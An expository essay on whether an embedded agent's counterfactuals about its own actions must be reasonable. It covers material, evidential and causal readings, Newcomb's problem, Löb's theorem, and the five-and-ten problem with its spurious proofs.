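# Must an Agent's Counterfactuals About Its Own Actions Be Reasonable?

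## Why an agent that knows itself has trouble asking "what if I did otherwise?"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. In most versions, the agent works out how good things would be under each option, then takes the one with the highest value. This requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were so. An action counterfactual is one whose "if" part is one of the agent's own available actions, whether or not the agent takes it. The "if" part of a counterfactual doesn't have to be false, despite the name. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), someone remarks that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now, and the remark supports the conclusion that he did take it.

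A person choosing between two jobs takes only one, so at least one of the counterfactuals behind the choice is about something that never happens. This usually causes no trouble, but it can when the agent is able to work out, before acting, which option it will take. The agent is then asking "what if I did otherwise?" about an action it knows, or can even prove, it won't take, and the answer may be absurd or have no content. There is disagreement about whether this is a fault in the agent or in the theory that describes it.

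### Agents outside and inside their worlds

In symbols, the recipe is to choose

$$\underset{a \in Actions}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ f(a),$$

where $f(a)$ is the value of what happens if the agent takes action $a$. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out what this notation takes for granted, namely that outcomes are a function of the action. A function has a value for every input, including the inputs that nobody ever gives it.

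For some agents the assumption is harmless. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game takes in button presses and puts out pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and ask what each press would do without thinking about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their main theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which sends actions to an environment that does not contain it and receives observations and rewards in return.

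Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about. No controller marks the boundary between her and the world. She is smaller than the world and made of the same stuff, so she can study herself as she studies anything else, and others can study and predict her. Her action is one more fact about the world. She takes only one action, and has no function that gives the outcome of each action she could have taken.

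Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the difficulty in its simplest form. A deterministic program in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action. To score the other actions, one has to construct a world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something that it does not do, and they knew of no satisfactory theory of how to construct such a world.

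### Three readings of "if I did A"

How serious the difficulty is depends on what "if I did A" means. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) gives an example that can be used for all three of the usual readings. Bob is in a hotel bathroom abroad and wants a hot shower. The right tap is marked "c" and the left tap is unmarked. Bob takes "c" to mean "cold" and concludes that the left tap gives hot water. He is in Italy, where "c" stands for *caldo* ("hot"), so his belief is wrong, but turning the left tap is a sensible choice given that belief. Suppose Bob has now decided and is certain that he will turn the left tap. What can he still think about turning the right one?

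Read as a **material conditional**, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. Since Bob is certain that he will not turn the right tap, he must accept "if I turn the right tap, I get cold water", and he must also accept the same sentence with hot water or anything else in place of cold water. No other truth table would do better, because the truth values of a counterfactual's parts do not determine the truth value of the whole. The first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows this with "if Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" and "if Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food". The first is false, given what she thought of consumerism, and the second is true, although every component of both is false.

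Bonanno is aware of the champagne problem but still defends the material conditional as good enough for deliberation. He explicitly assumes that, while deliberating, the agent considers it possible that it will take any of its available actions. Whether Bob believes the conditional then depends only on the possibilities in which he turns the right tap. Bonanno can cite several philosophers in support of this assumption, including Isaac Levi, whose slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Once Bob has chosen, Bonanno gives up the material reading and takes "If I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" to restate what Bob believed before he chose. The assumption is plausible for a man at a tap, but it is less clear what would guarantee that an agent that can read its own program doesn't know its choice while deliberating. Because the assumption excludes self-prediction,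 it gives no guidance to an agent that has already predicted its own action.

The **conditional expectation** of an action is the value the agent expects after adding "I take this action" to what it believes. It depends on conditional probabilities, which probability theory defines by

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \,\&\, B)}{P(A)}.$$

This works well while Bob is undecided. If he assigns probability 0.2 to turning the right tap ($A$), and 0.18 to turning it and getting cold water ($A \,\&\, B$), then his probability of cold water given the right tap is 0.9. As he grows surer that he will turn the left tap, both numbers shrink, but their ratio can stay the same. Once he is certain, $P(A) = 0$, so $P(A \,\&\, B) = 0$ as well, and the ratio is 0/0. Any number $x$ satisfies $x \cdot 0 = 0$, so Bob's probabilities don't favour one answer over another. The conditional expectation is therefore undefined,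 whereas the material conditional makes every answer true. Bob has no value for the right tap that he can compare with the value of the left.

A **causal counterfactual** concerns what an action would bring about. It holds fixed whatever the action does not causally influence, as Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. Bob imagines turning the other tap, with the plumbing as he believes it to be, and concludes that he would get cold water. He can do this even though he is certain that he won't turn that tap.

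A counterfactual needs a rule for what to hold fixed. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the example "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." To evaluate it, we keep the facts that the match was dry and oxygen was present, but drop the fact that the match never lit. Goodman found no way to say which facts to keep without relying on further counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed looking at the possible worlds closest to the actual one in which the "if" part holds. Judea Pearl's method starts from a graph of causes and effects, removes the arrows that lead into the action, sets the action directly, and traces the effects through the rest of the graph.

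Neither proposal removes the need for judgement. Suppose a friend who has no wish to die sits on the edge of a roof with no net below, and then climbs down. You could say that jumping would have killed your friend, or that your friend would have jumped only with a net in place and so would have survived. Gallow argues that the first claim holds fixed the missing net, the second holds fixed the missing death wish, and only the first is causal in his sense. With an embedded agent, even where to intervene is uncertain. Pearl's method needs a single node labelled "the agent's action", but Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains only transistors. The forum post *Decision theory* adds that a user of the method must still decide which cut represents the alternatives the agent "could" take.

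### Evidential and causal decision theory

The last two readings led to rival theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest conditional expectation, and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best expected effects. They give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The account here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only the opaque box, and nothing if it has foreseen that the agent will take both. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the conditional expectation is \$990,000 for taking only the opaque box and \$11,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT holds the prediction fixed because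 the choice cannot affect it. Taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so CDT recommends taking both. If the agent is already certain that it will take only the opaque box, EDT can no longer assign a value to taking both, but CDT still can.

### Supposing the logically impossible

CDT still has trouble with an agent that knows its own source code. Such an agent is in a worse position than Bob, who only knows a fact about himself. The output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 8. If the program $A()$ returns "left", then "$A()$ returns right" contradicts the definition of $A$. Asking what would happen if it returned "right" therefore supposes something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition like this a counterlogical.

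An agent can sometimes leave the mathematics unchanged and imagine only that its hand moves differently. But if an exact copy of the agent is running elsewhere, changing one output and not the other describes a world in which the same program gives two results on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should vary the algorithm's output instead, but this again requires it to imagine a mathematical impossibility. As MIRI observes, an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its source code already knows its action, because standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. More limited reasoners don't necessarily know their action, but they may still work it out.

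Standard accounts of counterfactuals give little help here. On these accounts, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part is true. If there are no such worlds, the counterfactual is vacuously true. So "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" is as true as "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician". Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept this and argue that such counterfactuals only seem false. Others add impossible worlds to the theory, and must then say which of those are closer than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even they disagree about whether all counterfactuals with logically impossible "if" parts are vacuous.

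Soares and Fallenstein give an example of how vacuous truth can mislead an evaluation. A program always outputs Low. The possible outputs High, Med and Low would be worth 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A second program tries to identify the best output by going through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some output leads to that outcome. The first program provably does not output Med. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it is also provable that if the program outputs Med, the result is worth 3. The evaluator may then report Med as the best choice. Blocking such proofs would require saying which laws of logic fail when an algorithm outputs something it does not output, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that this question is meaningful.

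### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

To make these questions exact, researchers often let the agent reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Numbers can encode sentences, proofs and programs, so PA can express "program $A$ returns right" and "there is a proof in PA of the sentence $P$". The second statement is usually written $\Box P$.

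It would be convenient if PA could prove $\Box P \to P$ for every sentence $P$: whatever has a proof is true. It cannot, and Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust. Martin Löb, answering a question of Leon Henkin's, showed that PA proves $\Box P \to P$ only in the trivial case where it already proves $P$. In symbols,

$$\text{if } PA \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } PA \vdash P,$$

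and PA also proves the formalized version, $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the full proof. A lemma of Gödel's gives a sentence $B$ such that PA proves $B \leftrightarrow (\Box B \to P)$. Reasoning inside PA, suppose $\Box B$. Then $\Box(\Box B \to P)$ holds. $\Box\Box B$ also holds, because PA proves that anything provable is provably provable. Together these give $\Box P$. So PA proves $\Box B \to \Box P$. If PA also proves $\Box P \to P$, then it proves $\Box B \to P$, which is equivalent to $B$. So PA proves $B$, hence $\Box B$, and hence $P$.

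A proof that an agent will do something can cause the agent to do it. For example, imagine a program that searches through all the proofs of PA in order and prints "left" if it finds a proof that it will print "left". This program does print "left", though it might seem that it would search forever. Let $P$ be the statement that the program prints "left". PA proves that if there is a proof of $P$, the program will find it and print "left", which is $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves $P$, so the program finds a proof and prints "left". In the five-and-ten problem, where an agent chooses between two banknotes, a proof of this kind leads the agent to take the smaller one.

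### The strict view and the permissive view

A counterfactual is reasonable if it meets a stated standard, which may be weaker or stronger. On the strict view, an agent's counterfactuals about its own actions must be reasonable for every option it considers, including those it is certain to reject. So if an agent chooses well but believes something absurd about a rejected option, either the agent or the theory that describes it falls short.

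On the permissive view, some of an agent's counterfactuals about its own actions may be unreasonable without the agent or its theory being at fault. The usual examples are cases where the agent makes the right choice anyway. Someone who holds this view can still object to an unreasonable counterfactual that leads to a bad choice.

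## What it could mean for a counterfactual to be reasonable

People who ask for reasonable counterfactuals have asked for at least five different things, usually one or two at a time. No single author gives the list below or its order. It runs roughly from modest standards to contested ones, and an agent can meet a later standard while failing an earlier one.

1. Truth for the action taken: if the agent takes an action, what it believed would follow does follow.
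2. Good choice: the agent gives its highest value to an action that really is best, whatever it believes about the others.
3. Accuracy for every option: the value the agent gives each action, taken or not, matches what would happen.
4. Agreement with conditional expectations: the value the agent gives each action equals what it expects after adding "I take this action" to its beliefs.
5. Respect for proof: if the agent has a proof that an action leads to an outcome, it accepts that the outcome would follow.

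An example shows how they differ. An agent has to cross town by train or by bus. The train would be worth 10 to it and the bus 6, and it takes whichever it values more. Here are five ways it might value the train and the bus.

| Value given to train | Value given to bus | Result | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | takes the bus, gets 6 | truth for the action taken | good choice |
| 12 | 6 | takes the train, gets 10 | good choice | truth for the action taken |
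| 10 | −100 | takes the train, gets 10 | truth for the action taken, good choice | accuracy |
| 10 | 6 | takes the train, gets 10 | truth for the action taken, good choice, accuracy | agreement, if the agent fears a certain fault (explained below) |
| 10 | −14 | takes the train, gets 10 | truth for the action taken, good choice, agreement (given the same fear) | accuracy, and respect for proof if the agent has proved that the bus yields 6 |

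### What taking an action can test

Demski, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, writes $C(A \mid B)$ for "if B were so, A would be so" and states truth for the action taken as an axiom:

$$C(A \mid B)\ \&\ B \to A.$$

Under the axiom, if the counterfactual "If I took the bus, I would get 6" is true and the agent takes the bus, it gets 6. In the possible-worlds accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis, the axiom follows from centring, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the rule that every world is the unique closest world to itself. If the agent takes the bus, the closest world in which it does so is the actual one, so the counterfactual is true only if the agent actually gets 6.

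Demski likes the axiom because it lets an agent test its counterfactuals by making B true and seeing whether A happens. But an agent that values the train at 4 and the bus at 6 passes this test every day. It takes the bus, gets 6 as expected, and never finds out that it undervalues the train, because the axiom does not constrain a counterfactual when B is false. The test is even weaker when outcomes depend on chance, since one bad journey does not refute a belief about the average.

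### Choosing well with a false belief

The agent that values the bus at −100 has an absurd belief about buses, but the belief does it no harm, because it takes the train, which is the better option, and gets what it expected. Its counterfactuals therefore meet the standard of good choice but not the standard of accuracy.

The same thing can happen to an agent that reasons by proof. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, study an agent that chooses by the best-to-worst proof search from the previous section. That search misjudged a different program, but it does better when the agent evaluates itself. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take the bus. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes the bus, it gets 10", because the "if" part is false. The search therefore succeeds at the first outcome it tries, which is 10.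 It cannot return the bus, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. So it returns the train, for which PA also proves 10, and the agent gets 10. In general, if PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent still gets the best outcome on its list, so a false belief about that action does no harm. If PA proves this of no action, the only implications the search finds are genuine.

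Soares and Fallenstein point out that which action is "best" depends on both the agent's preferences and the method used for counterfactuals. They imagine an agent that a machine will soon copy, after which the two copies will play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate. After the copying, CDT recommends defecting, even though the agent's preferences are the same, because neither copy's action affects the other's.

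So anyone who says that an agent chose well despite its bad counterfactuals is relying on better counterfactuals of their own. In the train example the payoffs are given, but in other cases a defender of the permissive view needs counterfactuals to work them out. This doesn't refute the view, since a theorist may well know things that the agent doesn't.

### What to measure accuracy against

It is harder to say what makes counterfactuals accurate in general than to agree on a particular one, such as what would happen if someone took the bus. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) argue that conditional chance is the norm for counterfactual supposition. On this view, when an agent imagines taking an action, the probability it gives each outcome should match the objective probability of that outcome given the action. This works for a coin toss, but it is less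 help with a deterministic program that was never going to take the bus. The chance of the program taking the bus was always zero, so the conditional chance, calculated as a ratio, is 0/0.

It is also not obvious that an agent should track causes. Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) holds that you should evaluate an action by what would likely happen if you performed it, and distinguishes this from evaluating what the action causes. If you and someone else each throw a drowning man a rope and he grabs yours, you have caused his rescue, even though he would have survived without you. Two agents could therefore value throwing the rope differently, and each could be accurate by one of these measures.

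Counterfactuals about logical impossibilities are the hardest to judge. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P equalling NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP. That description would seem just as sound after someone proved that P does not equal NP, even though in standard logic anything follows from a logically false supposition.

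### Conditional expectations and proofs

An agent's counterfactuals can be accurate for every option and still differ from its conditional expectations. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it concludes that something has damaged it, and it would pay a lot for a reset.

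The same can happen with the bus. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will take the train, and gives the other 1% to a circuit fault that would make it take the bus and would also cost 20 to repair. Its conditional expectation for the bus is then 6 − 20 = −14, because it would take the bus only if the fault occurred. Taking the bus doesn't cause faults, however, so by a causal measure the accurate value is 6, even though only −14 agrees with the conditional expectation. The agent takes the train with either value, but in Newcomb's problem a gap of this kind changes the choice. Demski sides with agreement, arguing that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it is sure to lose.

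Agreement cannot hold without limit. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, draws attention to a result that David Lewis published in 1976. Write $A > C$ for "if A were so, C would be so", and suppose that $P(A > C) = P(C \mid A)$ for all A and C, and that this remains true whatever the agent learns. Splitting the left side according to whether C is true gives

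$$P(A > C) = P(C \mid A \,\&\, C)\,P(C) + P(C \mid A \,\&\, \neg C)\,P(\neg C).$$

The first conditional probability on the right is 1 and the second is 0, so the sum is $P(C)$. Hence $P(C \mid A) = P(C)$, and no action makes any outcome more or less likely, which would make deliberation pointless. But the derivation assumes that the equality still holds after the agent learns how things turned out. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a standard that covers only the listed actions and only what the agent believes when it chooses.

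Respect for proof can fail even where agreement holds. Suppose the agent, which values the bus at −14, now proves from a description of its circuits that they repair the feared fault at no cost, so that taking the bus yields 6. If it leaves its probabilities alone, −14 still agrees with its conditional expectation, and it is ignoring a proof. Once it updates, the two standards come together. Let B be "I take the bus" and S be "I get 6". A proof of $B \to S$ rules out B without S, so $P(B \,\&\, \neg S) = 0$, and therefore

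$$P(S \mid B) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, S)}{P(B)} = 1$$

as long as $P(B)$ is above zero. An agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved, and whose counterfactuals match its conditional expectations, thus respects proof automatically.

Requiring counterfactuals to respect proofs can cause problems. If the agent proves that it will not take the bus, it can prove that taking the bus yields 6 and also that taking it yields 1,000. No single value respects both proofs, so following them can't give the agent an accurate value for the bus, or even a usable one. Demski wants an agent's probabilities to respect logic without its counterfactuals having to follow every proof, because of the Troll Bridge problem. In that problem, an agent stays off a bridge it could safely have crossed because it has a proof that crossing would be bad.

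### Why a good choice might not be enough

One reason to care that the agent values the bus at −100, even if it takes the train every day, is that people later reuse their beliefs about options they rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who thought about how an event could have gone otherwise, and made plans accordingly, did better in related situations. Suppose the railway cancels the train, and the agent can only take the bus or walk. Walking is worth 1, so the agent will walk if it still values the bus at −100.

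Whether the agent still values the bus at −100 after the train is cancelled depends on where the number came from. If it came from a mistaken belief about buses, it will carry over. But it may have come only from the agent's knowledge that it would take the train. For example, the agent may have proved that it wouldn't take the bus, and from that proved something silly about what would happen if it did. Cancelling the train removes that knowledge, and the silly belief may go with it. The case for accuracy is therefore stronger when errors come from ignorance of the world than when they are side effects of self-knowledge, which are the errors that trouble embedded agents.

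Shaffer asks for more for a different reason. He argues that a decision table is incomplete unless the agent can assign a well-defined probability to every statement of the form "if I did this and the world were in that state, this outcome would result". He uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook must break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage assumes that a rotten egg would ruin the other five. Shaffer imagines a world with different causal laws, where adding a rotten egg makes a good six-egg omelette and adding a good one destroys everything. If the egg is as likely to be good as rotten, his utilities make all three acts worth 3.5 under the ordinary laws. Under the strange laws, using the saucer is worth 2.5 and throwing the egg away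 is worth 4. (Shaffer gives 3.5 for the bowl under the strange laws, but his two figures, 2 and 6, average 4.) The cook therefore needs to know the causal laws to know which table to use.

Savage anticipated the complaint and proposed treating "does one bad egg spoil the omelette?" as another unknown state of the world. Shaffer replies that this works only when the choice of act doesn't affect the states' probabilities, and in many problems it does.

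Shaffer's requirement covers every act in the table, including those the agent will reject, but it is weaker than accuracy. It rules out undefined counterfactuals, such as a conditional expectation of 0/0 for the bus, but allows absurd ones. The agent that values the bus at −100 may have well-defined probabilities that are all wrong. Shaffer thinks that no existing theory meets the requirement, and he advises people who study human and machine planning to look outside decision theory.

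Soares and Fallenstein want counterfactuals to be accurate mainly so that agents can choose well. In 2015 they called for a general method of working out how other algorithms would behave if a given deterministic algorithm did something it does not do. Exact copies of the agent are the easy case. The method should also cover an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and opponents that have only an imperfect model of the agent. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists finding such a method as an open problem. It also lists a second problem, finding a theory of counterfactuals that "always identifies the best action available" to an agent. According to the agenda, solving the first problem seems necessary for a more general theory of counterfactuals. If someone found a way to choose well in every environment without such a method, much of this case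 for accuracy would no longer hold.

### Every case, the cases that arise, and the long run

The word "always" in that problem matters because each of the five standards can apply in every describable situation, in every situation the agent will actually meet, or only eventually, after the agent has had time to learn. When a standard applies is a separate question from which options it covers. For example, an agent might have accurate beliefs about both the train and the bus on every day it will ever travel, but absurd beliefs about both in some situation that never comes up.

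The argument for a universal demand is that nobody knows in advance which situations will come up. Soares and Fallenstein cite an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell ran on real hardware in 2002. In a simulation it would have evolved an oscillating circuit, but it instead turned the tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A guarantee limited to the situations the designers had in mind would not have covered this one.

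In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes a weaker requirement, that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal in real situations but may differ in some hypothetical ones. The hypothetical situations still matter because an agent that reasons about itself may have to consider what it would do if it had proved that some action was bad. If the two expectations had to be equal there too, the agent would have to respect the imagined proof, by the calculation above. Letting them differ leaves the agent free to take the action anyway, and Demski hopes that this will prevent the troublesome proof from succeeding.

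He also states a long-run version, in which an agent's learned counterfactuals eventually approach its learned conditional probabilities. He expects this only where the agent gets good feedback, and an agent gets no direct feedback on actions it never takes.

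## The five-and-ten problem: when a false counterfactual is harmless and when it decides the choice

Suppose you can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and you care only about how much money you get. You know that you will take the \$10. What would happen if you took the \$5 instead? If you think only about the bills, you predict that you would have \$5. If you also think about yourself, you know that you don't pass up the larger bill, so you may predict something like "I'd have to be blind!" Demski used this example under *Decision theory* to answer a reader, Konstantin Surkov, who asked what could be hard to formalize about such an easy choice. Demski says the absurd prediction is all right because you take the \$10 anyway.

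By the standards of the previous section, you choose well and your belief about the \$10 is true. Only your belief about the \$5 is inaccurate. The argument for tolerating it has three premises:

1. The purpose of an agent's counterfactuals about its own actions is to help it choose.
2. Only the counterfactual about the action it takes ever meets the facts, so an error about a rejected action can cost the agent something only by affecting its choice.
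3. If the rejected action really was worse, an accurate counterfactual would have led to the same choice.

It follows that an error about a rejected action does no harm if the action deserved rejection. The first premise is open to doubt, since people also reuse their beliefs about options they turned down. Ian Televan, another commenter on the post, in effect grants it and argues that nonsense about the actions an agent doesn't take is harmless as long as the agent still picks the best one. Televan's own deliberation works this way. Given a choice between A, worth 10, and B, worth 0, Televan imagines each and prefers A. Thinking harder about B would reveal a contradiction, because someone determined to take the best option would never take B. That leaves A as the only consistent possibility, so Televan takes it. Demski agrees that people reason like this, but replies that the problem is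 to formalize how to be "selectively blind" in a way that reliably gives good results.

The word "deserved" in the conclusion matters. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite case to the person with the two bills, in which an agent takes the \$5, knows it is doing so, and can't work out that it should take the \$10 because it makes absurd predictions about what would happen if it did. They find it hard to imagine a human in this position, but formal reasoners get into it easily.

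### How an agent proves its way to the \$5

*Embedded Agency* gives an example with two short programs, an agent A and a world U. Each can refer to the other's source code.

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
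    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent takes the \$10 unless it can prove that the \$5 is better. Since the \$5 is not better, you would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the \$10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the \$5. To see why, let $P$ be the sentence

$$(A() = 5 \to U() = 5)\ \&\ (A() = 10 \to U() = 0).$$

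1. Suppose that PA proves $P$.
2. A long enough search comes to this proof, unless it has already found another one with $x > y$. In both cases the agent returns 5, so $A() = 5$.
3. The world then also returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. Because $A() = 5$, the statement $A() = 10$ is false, so the second half of $P$, a material conditional, is true as well.
5. So if PA proves $P$, then $P$ is true. This reasoning uses nothing except the two programs, and PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves $\Box P \to P$.
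6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
7. The agent's search succeeds, and it takes the \$5.

Step 2 ignores that the agent searches for a limited time, so a proof might exist but be too long for it to find. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length deals with this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program called DupocBot, which cooperates with another program if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists once the length limit is high enough, so they do cooperate. A self-fulfilling proof can therefore lead to a good outcome, as it does for DupocBot, even though it costs the five-and-ten agent \$5.

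The second half of $P$ is a spurious counterfactual, which LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines as a spuriously low evaluation of an action that is provable only because it is self-fulfilling. The agent can prove that taking the \$10 is worth nothing because it takes the \$5, and it takes the \$5 because it can prove this.

PA also proves the true statement "If the agent takes the \$10, it gets \$10", which follows immediately from the source code of U. This doesn't contradict $P$, since both implications hold when the agent doesn't take the \$10. The agent ignores the accurate pair of values, $x = 5$ and $y = 10$, because it acts only on proofs that favour the \$5.

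Two readers, Jozdien and Eigil Rischel, asked why the same argument doesn't also prove that the agent takes the \$10. Suppose PA proved that the \$5 yields 0 and the \$10 yields 10. For this to make the agent take the \$10, its search would also have to find no proof in favour of the \$5. Ruling out such a proof within PA would require assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Rischel and another commenter, Gurkenglas, traced the asymmetry to the fact that the agent must find a proof to take the \$5 but must fail to find one to take the \$10.

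Televan objected that the program isn't a failed maximizer, because its code contains no instruction to maximize. Demski answered that its designer would still want it to do well, and that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident. Demski added that someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

### Agents that don't compare

The second premise of the permissive argument suggests a way out. If only the counterfactual about the chosen action is ever tested against the facts, perhaps an agent can do without the others. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a December 2013 workshop note, considers an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. If the goal is to get at least \$7, the agent can take the \$5 only after proving "if I take the \$5, I get at least \$7". It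 would then get only \$5, so the proved statement would be false. This can't happen if the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Such an agent never takes the \$5, and it needs no beliefs about the actions it rejects.

But someone has to choose the goal. With a goal of \$4, the agent could take either bill, and with a goal of \$12 it could never act. Fallenstein also considers agents that give up a fallback option only for an action they can prove is better. This is a natural design, since a realistic agent can seldom prove that it has found the best action. But such an agent has to compare two actions again, which again leaves it open to spurious proofs. The agent that takes the \$5 because of a spurious proof has this design, with the \$10 as its fallback.

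### Thinking longer and looking for short proofs

More thinking doesn't help the five-and-ten agent. If it searches too briefly to find the spurious proof in favour of the \$5, it takes the \$10. Once it finds that proof, it takes the \$5, and searching longer wouldn't change this because later proofs can't invalidate a theorem. The outcome gives it no reason for doubt either, since it receives the \$5 it predicted. The proof is valid, but the agent mistakenly uses a material conditional as if it described what would happen if the agent took the \$10.

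A fairer agent would search for any proof about what the two actions yield, whichever action the proof shows to be better, and act on the first one it finds. Its choice then depends on the order of the search. The proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short, so an agent that checks short proofs first takes the \$10, although spurious proofs can also be short.

cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, explains how this could go wrong. The name is the username of Vladimir Slepnev, and UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which his programs model. In his example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks that it is valid, and takes whatever action it shows to be best. The separate program searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every other action yields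 at most 5. By the same Löbian argument as before, this proof exists, and the agent takes action 1. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, compares the searcher's behaviour to motivated skepticism, since it rejects all the natural proofs and keeps looking until it finds the spurious one.

Now suppose that the world runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. A natural proof that taking the 10 is better has to go through this computation, which makes the proof long. The spurious proof doesn't depend on that branch of the program, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that prefers short proofs may find the spurious one first, even if nobody designed its search to mislead it.

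It is less clear that this must happen. When a reader asked whether an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length could be tricked into acting on a particular spurious proof, cousin_it didn't know. A commenter called gRR tried several times to prove an answer, but none of the attempts settled the question. The usual obstacle was that the Löbian argument needs the agent to act on one particular proof, and this agent might find a different one first. *Embedded Agency* later states, without proving it, that the shortest proof will be spurious in a complicated enough world. cousin_it's example does show that an agent can act on a valid proof and still choose badly.

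### Removing only the harmful errors

In a later post, the same author turned to agents that consider everything they can prove before they choose. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, starts with an agent that has a single decision, whether to act. Let $A$ be "the agent acts" and $O$ be "the desired outcome happens". The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to the outcome:

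$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \to O).$$

$A$ appears on both sides, so the sentence refers to itself. Provability logic still guarantees a solution, called a fixed point, because $A$ appears on the right-hand side only inside the provability operator. If acting brings about the outcome, so that $O$ is $A$, then $A \to O$ is trivially provable and the agent acts. If acting prevents the outcome, so that $O$ is "not $A$", the solution is that the agent acts only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent doesn't act, and the desired outcome happens in this case too.

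With more actions and outcomes, the procedure has two steps:

1. List every pair of an action and an outcome for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome happens". If there are none, take any action.
2. Find the best outcome on the list and take the action paired with it. If several actions are paired with it, take whichever comes first in a fixed order.

This leads to the same choices as the search from best to worst in the previous section. cousin_it originally wrote that spurious implications would be unprovable for such an agent. Fallenstein replied with a counterexample, the five-and-ten problem with \$5 and \$10 as the only possible outcomes and the \$10 action first in the tie-breaking order.

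PA proves that taking the \$10 yields \$10, so this pair is on the list. No outcome is better, and the \$10 action wins every tie, so the agent takes the \$10 whatever else is on the list. PA can follow this reasoning too. It therefore proves that the agent won't take the \$5, and from this it proves "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$10". The list now has three entries:

| Provable implication | Kind |
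|---|---|
| taking the \$10 yields \$10 | genuine |
| taking the \$5 yields \$5 | genuine |
| taking the \$5 yields \$10 | spurious |

Both actions appear to yield \$10, the tie-breaking order favours the \$10 action, and the agent gets \$10. (Fallenstein's use of "spurious" is wider than LessWrong's, since this implication makes the \$5 look better than it is.)

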